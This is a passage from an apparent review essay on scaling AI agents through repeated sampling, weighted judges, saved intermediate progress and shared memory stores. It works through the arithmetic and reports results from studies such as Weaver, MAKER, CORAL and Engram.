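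In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) had a small Llama model attempt each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27 per cent of the time, and choosing the most common answer raised this to 45 per cent. Almost all of that gain came within the first 64 attempts, although the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising, to 88 per cent. The correct answer appeared in more than half of the attempts on only 20 per cent of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes depended on the wrong answers being split among several alternatives.

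Voting therefore suits agents that are already fairly good at a task. If an agent is right in only one attempt out of a hundred, its most common answer will rarely be the correct one. Voting also requires answers that match exactly, which is easy for numbers but not for programs, since two correct programs may have almost no lines in common.

### Combining weak judges

A user could instead ask several models to judge each attempt. Iyengar tested this by having eight models judge a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to the same kind of mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1 per cent of correct answers but also 50.7 per cent of wrong ones. The majority of nine such verdicts accepted 95.5 per cent of correct answers and 53.4 per cent of wrong ones.

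Iyengar proved that extra verdicts lower the limit on a task when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Here they increased the acceptance of wrong answers by a factor of 1.052 and that of correct ones by 1.026, and the final accuracy hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further verdicts mostly repeated the error. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

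Counting every judge equally also wastes information, because some are much better than others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a method that gives each judge a weight. Learning good weights normally requires many answers that people have already marked as right or wrong, but Weaver estimates its weights mainly from how often the judges agree.

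Weaver first converts every score to a yes or a no and drops the least useful judges. It assumes that, once we know whether an answer is correct, one judge's verdict gives no further information about another's. How often any two judges agree then depends only on how reliable each is and on the share of answers that are correct. Weaver estimates that share from a small labelled sample, about 1 per cent of the data. The agreement rates of all the pairs then give enough equations to estimate each judge's reliability, and Weaver uses these estimates to pick the answer most likely to be correct.

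Saad-Falcon and colleagues applied this to 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, using 33 judges and scoring models. Across four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, the average results were:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Equal-weight average of ten scoring models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 91.9% |

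Weaver also slightly beat a single answer from o3-mini, a stronger model of the time, which scored 86.7 per cent. This result is the best reply to Stroebl and colleagues, because it shows that a better checker can raise the ceiling a long way. Weaver helped smaller models less. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and judges no larger, it reached 70.0 per cent, below the 71.6 per cent that the larger model got from majority voting.

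Weaver's gains may not carry over to every set of questions. On data released with Weaver, Iyengar found that choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86 to 93 per cent accuracy on mathematics but only about 43 per cent on a larger set of GPQA questions, less than a single judge achieved. One possible reason is that Weaver assumes its judges make errors independently, so judges that accept the same wrong answers will look more reliable than they are.

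Running more than thirty judges on every answer takes a lot of computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the judges' combined verdict, and it kept about 98 per cent of their accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation. This adds a training step but doesn't change the model that produces the answers.

### What evidence restores the gain

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) asked how good the evidence has to be to tell a success from a failure. They first proved that high coverage, meaning a high chance that at least one proposal is correct, does not guarantee any ability to pick out the correct ones. Suppose a task has ten possible moves, nine good and one bad, and a model proposes all ten equally often whichever one is bad. Almost any handful of proposals contains a good move, but even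 a million proposals would give no information about which move is bad. In practice, a model often proposes correct answers more frequently than wrong ones, and majority voting exploits this, but high coverage does not guarantee it.

Their main theorem describes what is enough. An agent makes k attempts at a step, each good with probability at least p. A critic examines each attempt m times, never rejects a good one and rejects a bad one with probability at least β each time. A comparator then looks at every pair of survivors r times, and between a good and a bad attempt it prefers the good one with probability at least ½ + σ. The attempt that wins the most pairings goes forward. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of failure at that step is at most

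(1 − p)^k + k²(1 − β)^m e^(−2rσ²).

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that no attempt is good. The rest of the bound limits the chance of choosing a bad attempt when a good one exists. A bad attempt survives all m examinations with probability at most (1 − β)^m. The exponential limits the chance that most of r comparisons favour it over a good one, and k² accounts for the number of pairs. Any advantage over a coin toss is therefore sufficient if the comparator can repeat its judgement often enough.

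But "often enough" can mean thousands of comparisons. With eight attempts and no critic, pushing the selection error below 1 per cent takes about 30 comparisons per pair if the advantage σ is 0.4, about 440 if it is 0.1, and about 2,700 if it is 0.04. These figures are cautious upper bounds. The greater difficulty is that repeated comparisons may not be independent, since a judge that misreads a program once will often misread it the same way again.

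The experiments show both the gain and this limit. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, made eight attempts to fix each of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, then compared its fixes in pairs. It judged each pair in both orders, and a fix won only if the model chose it both times. The selection did not use the hidden tests.

A single attempt solved 67.0 per cent of the tasks, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0 per cent. The full method, which uses both critics and comparisons, solved 76.4 per cent, achieving 78 per cent of the possible gain over a single attempt. In 89 per cent of the remaining failures, none of the eight repairs was correct. Comparisons alone solved 75.5 per cent with one vote per pair, 76.2 per cent with three and 75.9 per cent with fifteen, so increasing the votes beyond three did not help.

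Sunkaraneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and tasks, using eight attempts in the first four rows below and five in the last two. On SWE-bench, the simple rule was to choose the repair most similar to the others. On the two sets of mathematics problems it was a majority vote, and on LiveCodeBench it was to use the visible tests.

| Tasks | Model making the attempts | One attempt | Simple rule | Model judges | Coverage |
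|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 79.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 62.6% | 61.0% | 74.8% |
| MATH, hardest levels | Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 58.6% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| GSM-Plus, word problems | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.2% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 81.0% |
| miniF2F, hard formal proofs | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 19.5% | none | 25.0% | 32.3% |

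The large gains in mathematics may partly reflect the judge's own ability to solve the problems, because the judge, Qwen3-1.7B, belongs to a newer generation than the models it judged. The judge also used 98 per cent of all the tokens. The result for GPT-5.4 nano is better evidence for the argument about fixed models, because that model selected among its own attempts. The gain on the formal proofs was small enough to be due to chance, and the judges worked without the proof checker, which would have found every correct proof in the pool.

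Even the least successful of these models averages about one success in five. The judges would have to be much stricter for an agent with a 1 per cent chance of success. One critic, Qwen3.6-27B, accepted 94 per cent of the correct software repairs but also 96 per cent of the wrong ones, so its approval did not help to tell them apart.

Better information can improve such a judge. Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a set of repairs fixed and let the comparing model read the surrounding code as well as the proposed changes. Its advantage σ rose from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of tasks solved from 67.0 to 69.6 per cent, while coverage stayed at 79.2 per cent. But a judge with the wrong criteria does harm. On CommonGen, a writing task that requires a text to include certain concepts, model judges lowered the success rate from 80.5 to 73.0 per cent.

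Model judges are unnecessary when a reliable check is available. On Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about rearranging stacked blocks, the first plan was correct 59.5 per cent of the time. With five plans per puzzle, model judges and an ordinary program that checks whether a plan works both raised this to 99.0 per cent, but the judges' method used about six times as many tokens.

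## Why keeping partial successes changes the arithmetic

A checker can test each stage of a task as well as the final result. If each stage that passes is saved and holds, as the third premise requires, a failure means repeating one stage instead of starting over. We assume for now that the checker makes no mistakes.

### Starting again or carrying on

Take a task of twenty stages and an agent that gets each stage right half the time. Without saved work, the agent returns to stage one after every failure, so it can only finish by succeeding twenty times in a row. Let p be the chance of success at a stage and E(n) the expected number of stage attempts before the agent gets n in a row. The agent first has to get n − 1 in a row, which takes E(n − 1) attempts on average. It then makes one more attempt, and with probability 1 − p this fails and the agent is back at the beginning. Therefore

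E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E(n),

which rearranges to E(n) = (E(n − 1) + 1)/p. When p is a half, one success takes 2 attempts, two in a row take 6, three take 14, and twenty take 2,097,150. The general solution is (p^(−n) − 1)/(1 − p).

When work is saved, each stage takes 1/p attempts on average, which is two here. These averages add, so the 20 stages take 40 attempts in total. Without saving, a single run has to succeed at every stage, so the probabilities multiply. A twenty-first stage would double the average number of attempts needed without saving, but would add only two when work is saved.

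A strong agent gains much less from saving its progress. If it gets each stage right 95 per cent of the time, it needs about 36 attempts without saving and 21 with it.

### Saving and sharing

If each attempt at a stage takes one round and has a 10 per cent chance of success, as in the payroll example, an agent that saves its progress needs an average of 20/0.1, or 200, rounds.

Suppose ten agents work at once and each saves its progress in a private folder. The chance that a particular agent is still unfinished after t rounds is the chance of fewer than twenty successes in t attempts:

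Q(t) = the sum, for j from 0 to 19, of C(t, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(t − j).

The probability that all ten agents are unfinished after t rounds is Q(t)^10. Summing this over t = 0, 1, 2, ... gives an expected time of about 140 rounds until the fastest agent finishes. The best-of-N figures give a similar answer of 137 rounds, since one agent's finishing time has a standard deviation of about 42 rounds and the best of ten is usually about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

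If the ten agents share each finished stage, the group moves on as soon as any of them succeeds. The chance of that in a given round is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent, so a stage takes about 1.54 rounds and all twenty take about 31.

| Arrangement | Expected rounds | Stage attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, nothing saved | 110 billion billion | 110 billion billion |
| One agent, progress saved | 200 | 200 |
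| Ten agents, private folders | 140 | 1,400 |
| Ten agents, shared folder | 31 | 307 |

Private folders help so little because an agent's good and bad luck largely cancel out over twenty stages, and the winner has to be lucky on its own throughout. With a shared folder, the group benefits from whichever agent is lucky at each stage. The group still makes about 50% more attempts than the single agent, because two or more agents sometimes finish the same stage in the same round.

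Ten agents that share are therefore about six and a half times as fast as one agent with saved progress. With a deadline of 50 rounds, a single agent that saves its progress has about a one in 40 million chance of finishing, ten with private folders have about a one in four million chance, and ten that share finish more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the limit is 500 attempts instead of 50 rounds, this advantage disappears, because a single agent making all 500 in a row would almost certainly finish too. All these figures assume that sharing takes no time or resources.

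### Watchmakers and blind variation

The same arithmetic explains why Hora, the watchmaker who builds stable subassemblies, prospers while Tempus loses his shop. Simon supposes that each watch has 1,000 parts and that either man has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted each time he adds one. Tempus completes only 44 of every million watches he starts. Hora has to make 111 assemblies of ten pieces for each watch, but he completes nine out of ten of the assemblies he starts.

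Simon combines three ratios to compare how long Tempus and Hora take to make a watch. Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies per watch. But Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption, while Hora loses about five, a ratio of 20. Tempus also has to start about 20,000 times as many assemblies as Hora for each one he completes. Tempus therefore takes roughly 4,000 times as long per watch (20 × 20,000 / 111).

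The formula for E(n) gives about half that. With a 99 per cent chance of success per part, Tempus adds about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of about 2,000. Simon's figure is too high because it treats all of Hora's attempts as five parts long, although most reach all ten without interruption. Simon did not want biologists to take the number seriously. He concluded that the time a complex form needs to evolve depends critically on how many stable intermediate forms exist and how they are distributed.

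Two years before Simon's paper, Donald Campbell published *Blind variation and selective retention in creative thought as in other knowledge processes* (1960). Campbell proposed that knowledge grows when people or organisms produce variations without knowing which will work, a selection process picks some of them, and those become the starting point for further variations. The variations are "blind" because their outcomes are unknown, but they need not be random. According to *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021), the article divided both philosophers and psychologists for half a century. Simon, for example, described the trial and error of human problem solving as highly selective. The dispute matters little for the arithmetic, because whatever a model knows about a stage raises p.

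Principia Cybernetica Web's *Blind Variation and Selective Retention* divides Campbell's formula into three principles. The second, "asymmetric transitions", comes between variation and retention and allows a new variation to settle into a stable state. In the payroll project, the folder makes transitions asymmetric because a success adds a stage and a failure leaves the finished stages untouched. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, call the process a ratchet and argue that it can explain many things outside biology.

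### When a saved step is real progress

A saved step helps if the agents can achieve it, if they can check it on its own, if it stays valid later and if it leads towards the goal. Each condition can fail while the others hold.

With saved work, the expected number of attempts is the sum of 1/p over all the stages, where p is the chance that an attempt at a stage succeeds, so one very hard stage can outweigh the rest. If nineteen stages succeed one time in ten and the last succeeds one time in 100,000, the task takes 100,190 attempts on average, all but 190 of them at the last stage. A mathematical proof can be like this, with one original idea among many routine steps.

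Some stages can't be usefully tested alone. In a new file format, for example, the code that writes files and the code that reads them may be testable only together. If each half succeeds one time in ten, both are right in one joint attempt out of a hundred. Each joint attempt covers two stages, so the pair takes 200 stage attempts, compared with 20 if each half could be tested separately. If agents can only test blocks of m stages, the whole twenty-stage task takes 20/p^m stage attempts, where p is the success rate for each stage. With p at 10 per cent, that is 2,000 for blocks of two and 200,000 for blocks of four.

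A joint test also gives less information when it fails. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) models a task as many small claims, with checks that each cover a few of them. A passing check clears every claim it covers, but a failing check identifies the faulty claim only if all the others it covers are already known to be right. The paper's example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic slip in the third step. Every check that includes this step fails, but a failed check alone does not show which step to redo. Some groups of claims remain unresolved however many rounds the agents run.

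Later work can also break a finished step, as when a repair to one part of a program causes a fault in another. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of finishing the next stage and a 5 per cent chance of breaking the most recent one. The expected number of attempts then rises from 200 to 380. If the chance of breakage is 10 per cent, the expected number is 2,100, and at 20 per cent it is about 21 million. Once losses are more common than gains, saving finished work helps little. Software developers guard against breakage by rerunning all the earlier tests after every change, which works as long as those tests catch the damage.

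Even a step that passes its test and stays valid can lead away from the goal. For example, a machine could have twenty switches and a score equal to the number that are off, except that it scores 100 when all twenty are on. Agents start from a random setting, change one switch at a time and keep every change that raises the score. Unless at least nineteen switches start on, which has a chance of about one in 50,000, every improvement turns another switch off. The agents end up with all the switches off and a score of 20, which no single change can improve. More agents would only get there sooner. Agents that guessed whole settings at random and saved nothing would find the score of 100 after about a million guesses.

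Agents trying to speed up a slow sorting program can get stuck in the same way. Each small change makes the program a little faster, but a much better method may require a rewrite that runs slower until it is complete. A group that keeps only the fastest version so far will reject the unfinished rewrite. To avoid this, it has to keep some slower versions or explore several approaches separately.

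Simon gave a reason to expect that many tasks can still be divided up. He called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out within each room in a few hours but take days to even out across the building. Simon thought that such systems are common in nature and society, though very rare among all conceivable systems. Saving completed steps works well for a task with this structure because work on one part seldom disturbs the others. Someone still has to find the weak links and divide the task along them.

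### How false acceptances compound

Suppose the checker passes every correct attempt but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. If an agent succeeds at a stage one time in ten, the formula for accepted attempts gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), so about 91.7 per cent of accepted stages are right. The chance that all twenty stages are right is about 0.917^20, or 18 per cent.

The project also appears to go better than with a perfect checker, because the group passes all twenty stages after about 183 attempts instead of 200. With the same checker, an agent that succeeds half the time would have an 82 per cent chance of getting all twenty stages right. For the weaker agent to have a 90 per cent chance, the checker could pass no more than about one in 1,700 wrong attempts.

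A reliable test of the finished product limits the damage. If the group started from scratch whenever that test failed, it would need 5.6 complete builds on average, or about 1,000 stage attempts. That is five times as many attempts as with a perfect checker, but still far fewer than if the group saved nothing.

A shared folder spreads each error to every agent, so ten agents that build on the same accepted stages have a single 18 per cent chance of a sound result. If the agents kept private folders and their errors were independent, each would have its own 18 per cent chance, and at least one would reach a sound result about 86 per cent of the time. A final test would still have to identify a sound result, and the ten agents would make about 1,800 attempts in total, six times as many as the group that shares.

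Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik assume that a check may be inconclusive but never passes a wrong step. They acknowledge that real code can pass a fixed set of tests and still be wrong. Their results therefore apply better to groups with proof checkers than to groups that rely on ordinary tests or model judges.

### A million steps without an error

To have a 95 per cent chance of completing a million dependent steps without error, a system could accept a wrong answer at no more than about one step in 20 million. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an attempt to reach this standard with small models. The AI lab of the technology company Cognizant developed the system, called MAKER, with the University of Texas at Austin.

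The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an earlier Apple study found that the leading reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves.

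MAKER gives every move to a new agent. The agent reads the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, then returns one move and the resulting position, which the next agent starts from. Every agent used gpt-4.1-mini at a low temperature, and roughly one answer in a thousand was wrong. At that rate, a single run of a million moves would have practically no chance of finishing without an error.

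No outside program checked the moves. Several agents answered the same step, and MAKER accepted the first answer that was k votes ahead of every other. To find how reliable this is, let p be the chance that a vote is right, and suppose that all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. For every sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror image, with the right and wrong votes exchanged, that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The chance that the vote settles on the right answer is therefore

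1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of getting all s steps right is this expression to the power of s. With one wrong vote in a thousand and 1,048,575 steps, a required lead of one vote gives practically no chance of a perfect solution. A lead of two gives 35 per cent and a lead of three gives 99.9 per cent. The smallest lead that achieves a target probability t is

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

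The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a lead of four would be enough for a billion moves. The expected total is about sk/(2p − 1) votes, or a little over three per move. If each agent had to make m moves at once, the number of votes would grow exponentially with m, as the number of attempts does for blocks of stages that agents can only test together.

The researchers used this formula to choose a model before the full run. Among the proprietary models they tested, gpt-4.1-nano cost the least per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest expected total cost. They estimated that choosing it saved thousands of dollars. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper, but the service that hosted it was less reliable.

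MAKER solved the puzzle without error when a move needed a three-vote lead to be chosen. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, as the theory predicts.

But the errors were not fully independent. If every move had been equally hard, both of the first two votes would have been wrong on only one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. MAKER instead discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, because both are signs of a confused agent. This removed some of the shared errors. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers, the agents had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

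More votes cannot correct a step where most agents make the same mistake. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters who sometimes share a failure. If each voter is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in about 0.09 per cent of cases. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a shared failure, during which each voter is wrong 90 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in about 1.1 per cent of cases. A long task would then typically go wrong within about a hundred steps. MAKER succeeded because steps where most agents make the same mistake are very rare in a puzzle where all the moves are alike.

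The voting rule would also fail with weak agents. If an agent is right one time in ten and its wrong answers agree, the first answer to lead by three votes is right only about once in 730 steps. The agents in MAKER are almost always right on a single move and are weak only in relation to the whole puzzle.

### Who supplied the steps

The main objection to the experiment is that people had already solved the hard part. Every prompt gave the agent a two-rule strategy that a few lines of code could follow perfectly. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

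The researchers acknowledge that they tested only execution. They deliberately separated it from insight so they could tell which of the two caused a failure. They also report that when models have to find a strategy themselves, they most often suggest this same one. Cognizant describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names idea generation and planning as the next step.

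Cognizant also presents MAKER as showing an advantage of many agents over one, because no single model had achieved the result. In that comparison, the single model has to produce all the moves in one run without tools. An agent that could write and run code could produce them with a short program. As in the payroll example, one agent restarted for every vote could also do the same work more slowly, so the experiment is stronger evidence for saving small steps than for using a group.

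The researchers also made a first attempt to let agents find the steps themselves. In a second system, also built on gpt-4.1-mini, some agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others vote on the proposals. The system keeps splitting the parts until they are simple enough to solve, then combines the answers, with a vote at every stage. The researchers tested it on multiplication, which is hard for language models without tools when the numbers are long. Accuracy rose with the number of votes, until the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers, well above a single agent's accuracy.

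This partly answers the objection, because nobody gave the agents the division into steps. But many textbooks explain how to split up a long multiplication, so the models had probably seen many examples in training. A research problem may have no known division into easy steps, and finding one may be as hard as solving the problem. The researchers call this the central question for how widely their method can apply.

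## What lasts after an agent stops, and how later agents use it

Each agent in MAKER received the previous move and the disk positions in its prompt. On most tasks, an agent has to find what earlier agents left and decide what is worth reading. The fourth premise depends mainly on how well agents do this, because storing the results is easier.

### What a store can hold

The payroll folder has so far held only working code. A fuller store could hold at least five kinds of record.

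| Kind of record | Example from the payroll project | What a later agent avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Working artefact | The code for stages one to six | Writing it again |
| Score | Test results and running time for each version | Guessing which version to build on |
| Failure | A date library that gets leap years wrong | Trying the same library |
| General lesson | The old program stores all amounts in pence | Discovering this from a bug |
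| Open task | Stage nine has no test for unpaid leave | Searching for what remains |

One file can hold several of these. In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents worked to reduce the number of processor cycles that a program needs. One agent left a note about a change that cut the count from 1,187 to 1,181. The note explained why the change worked and why a similar change elsewhere slowed the program, and listed what to try next.

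A context window, the text a model can read at one time, disappears when the agent stops, so it is not a store. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a paper on agents that work on long tasks, points out that a model has no real long-term memory if nothing carries over between sessions, however much text it can read at once. A message read once, only by its recipient, doesn't help an agent that starts the next day either. A model's weights do last, but changing them would produce a different model.

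### Why one long session is not enough

Even an agent that never stopped would need a store, because its context window eventually fills up and the harness then has to cut or summarise the older text. Models also tend to use some parts of a long text better than others, even when the text is well below the limit.

Long sessions often bring diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's mean score on a task of classifying nodes in a network rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. The extra six hours would have had to add about 3.4 points to match running twice as many six-hour agents and keeping the best result. Wang and colleagues link this to a slowdown that Liu and colleagues described in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026).

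*Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon* (Mang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent that revises its work for hours does better than one that keeps making new attempts. Suppose one competitor makes a independent attempts and another makes b, with all scores drawn from the same distribution. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first competitor wins with probability a/(a + b). A competitor with twice as many attempts as its opponent wins two times out of three, an advantage of about 120 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. Every further doubling adds the same amount. An agent that learns from its earlier work should gain more than this per doubling.

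Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each attempted a 2022 programming contest in five 24-hour runs. Both improved quickly in the first few hours, but by the end extra time was helping them less than repeated sampling would have. The best human contestants started more slowly, kept improving for two weeks and finished well ahead. This was a single contest, and newer models may keep improving for longer.

Part of the slowdown occurs simply because agents stop working. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66 per cent of the runs, the agent decided to stop, typically after about a third of its time. These early stops explain 28 per cent of the late flattening in the average score. Starting a new run whenever an agent quit added 4.4 points out of 100 within the same time limit.

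Restarting an agent that is still working is usually a mistake, because a restart from nothing throws away its progress.

- In the data of Zheng and colleagues, giving a working run's remaining time to a fresh one cost 5.8 points on AutoLab and 5.1 on a second benchmark.
- *Continue or Restart?* (2026) used recorded runs of coding agents to work out what restarts after 20,000 tokens would have achieved. In 216 of 224 configurations, they solved fewer tasks at a higher average cost than letting the agents continue. Almost all runs needed more tokens than a restart would have left them.
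- *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that write programs to control robots, compared one session of 60 minutes with the best of three sessions of 20 minutes. The long session was better by 14.5 to 31.9 points for four of the five models. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually had its first success within 20 minutes and gained only 2.9 points.

With a store, an agent can start with an empty context window and still keep the earlier work. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested this on three hard tasks in which an agent had to rebuild an existing program. In one arrangement, the agent resumed the same conversation each time it stopped, while in the other, a new session began periodically with an empty conversation and the code written so far. Both could use up to 20 hours of agent time.

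The new sessions, which started fresh with inherited code, made faster early progress than the resumed agent on all three tasks, with both models tested. The resumed agent tended to keep making small edits to the same code with little improvement. However, the new sessions finished clearly ahead in only one case, when GPT-6.1 Sol worked on a program for displaying differences between files.

### Archives of scored programs

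The simplest design that goes beyond a single saved version is an archive of many programs and their scores. FunSearch (2024) introduced it for language models, and AlphaEvolve (2025) extended it from single functions to whole codebases. Both repeat the same loop:

1. A fixed rule chooses one or more high-scoring programs from the archive as parents.
2. The model reads the parents and writes a new variant.
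3. An evaluator runs the variant and scores it.
4. The variant joins the archive, where high scorers become parents in turn and low scorers eventually drop out.

The rule for choosing parents matters because a search that always builds on the best program soon contains mostly variants of that program. FunSearch divides its archive into "islands", populations of programs that develop separately. AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates by their features and keeps the best of each kind. A slow program can then survive if it is the best of an unusual kind, which helps when a better method starts out slower.

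The model in this loop makes few decisions. It receives programs and scores, but not the reasoning behind them, and it can't choose to run an experiment or return to an old idea. Qu and colleagues' system, CORAL, leaves these decisions to the agents. An agent looks at the ranking of earlier attempts, reads any notes it finds useful, picks a version to build on and edits it, often running its own tests. When it submits the result, a grader whose code it can't see returns a score.

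CORAL then saves a record of the attempt with its score, the version it was based on and the grader's comments, even if the program crashed or got worse. Any agent can return to any earlier version. The harness prompts the agents to write a note after each submission and to condense the shared notes after every ten submissions. After five submissions without improvement, it prompts an agent to try something fundamentally different.

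The researchers compared a single CORAL agent with three systems that use fixed rules, on six problems from mathematics and five from computer systems. All four used Claude Opus 4.6. CORAL equalled or beat the other systems on every task, in no more time than any of them had. It usually needed 5 to 20 evaluations, while the others needed 60 to 100. This measure favours CORAL, however, because its agents do a lot of work between evaluations.

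The largest difference was on the task where the agents had to reduce a program's cycle count, which began at 147,734. OpenEvolve, in the table below, is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

| Method | Evaluations | Cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best result before the experiment | – | 1,363 |
| OpenEvolve | 363 | 2,740 |
| CORAL, one agent | 56 | 1,350 |
| CORAL, four agents | 596 | 1,103 |

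CORAL differs from OpenEvolve in its agents' freedom to test and plan as well as in its store, so the comparison doesn't show how much the store contributed. But agents in the four-agent run did use each other's work. They built 36 per cent of their attempts on another agent's version, and 17 per cent of those attempts brought an improvement, compared with 9 per cent of all attempts. Two thirds of the new records came from these attempts. Some of this advantage may come only from agents choosing the most promising versions to build on.

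### A succession of agents with handover notes

*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Engram, a system in which agents work one after another. It is unrelated to the paper *ENGRAM* mentioned earlier. Because only one agent works at a time, any gain from the store can't be due to agents working in parallel.

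Each agent begins with an empty context window and reads the Research Digest, a short file in which its predecessors summarised what they tried, what they learned, what failed and what they would do next. It can also look up details in the Archive, which holds all earlier code, logs and results. The agent forms a hypothesis, writes code to test it, runs a simulation and analyses the outcome, then repeats these steps until it decides to finish. It then saves its files in the Archive, adds a summary to the Digest and hands over to the next agent.

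The main test was to copy a large dataset from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible within a time limit. Data can travel through intermediate regions to avoid expensive connections. The best published solution by human experts cost $626. Each method had ten runs of up to 100 simulations, and all used OpenAI's o3.

| Method | Average cost of the best solution |
|---|---|
| One agent | $902.6 |
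| Evolution of Heuristics, an evolutionary method | $782.2 |
| One agent that summarises its earlier work | $765.7 |
| OpenEvolve | $728.0 |
| FunSearch | $718.5 |
| Glia, best of four independent agents | $705.8 |
| Succession of agents, passing on only the best code | $700.3 |
| Engram without the Digest | $682.0 |
| Engram without the Archive | $667.3 |
| Engram | $664.8 |

Glia's agents work much like Engram's but share nothing with one another, so Glia's result serves as a best-of-N baseline. Engram's solutions were about 6 per cent cheaper than Glia's.

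Most of the improvement over a single agent came from the simplest part of the design, passing the best code to a fresh agent, which lowered the average cost by $202. Adding the Digest and the Archive lowered it by another $36. The single agent also ran fewer useful experiments before it exhausted its context, so part of the $202 reduction comes from using more of the budget. Either the Digest or the Archive alone gave most of the benefit of both, but removing the Digest did more harm than removing the Archive.

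The methods had equal simulation budgets but spent different amounts on model use. A run of Engram or Glia cost about $30, compared with $6.67 for OpenEvolve and $5.42 for FunSearch. For the price of one Engram run, a user could run either of the latter two at least four times and keep the best solution. The best solution from any evolutionary run had a cost of $640, which is lower than the average for Engram's solutions, although Engram's best was $625. So at equal spending the gap might be much smaller.

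The notes still helped when the agents used a stronger model. With GPT-5.2 and a hint to treat the task as a formal optimisation problem, Engram averaged $622 and OpenEvolve $631. Without the hint, Engram stayed at about $622 but OpenEvolve rose to $817. The store helped most when the agents had to find the right approach themselves. On some of the other eight problems, the two systems were nearly equal. For example, in reordering database tables, Engram scored 0.721, Glia 0.719 and OpenEvolve 0.714.

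### Memories of lessons and skills

Some stores keep knowledge separate from any one solution, so that agents can apply it to a new version or even a new task. This knowledge can be a lesson, which is a statement in words, or a skill, which is a procedure, often with a script that carries it out. For example, one CORAL agent saved a skill for reordering the columns of a database. The skill included the formula for ranking columns, the method's score, and advice to use the method as a starting point for more advanced ones.

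To find out whether such records help, Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from writing notes and skills.

| Task | With notes and skills | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a program's cycles (lower is better) | 1,350 | 1,601 |
| Packing shapes into a grid (higher is better) | 80.2 | 77.3 |
| Scheduling database transactions (higher is better) | 4,566 | 4,444 |

The results were worse on all three tasks, by 19 per cent on the first and 3 to 4 per cent on the others. This is good evidence that the notes helped, but not that they helped because agents read them later. Writing a note also makes an agent think about what just happened, and the experiment removed this reflection along with the later reading.

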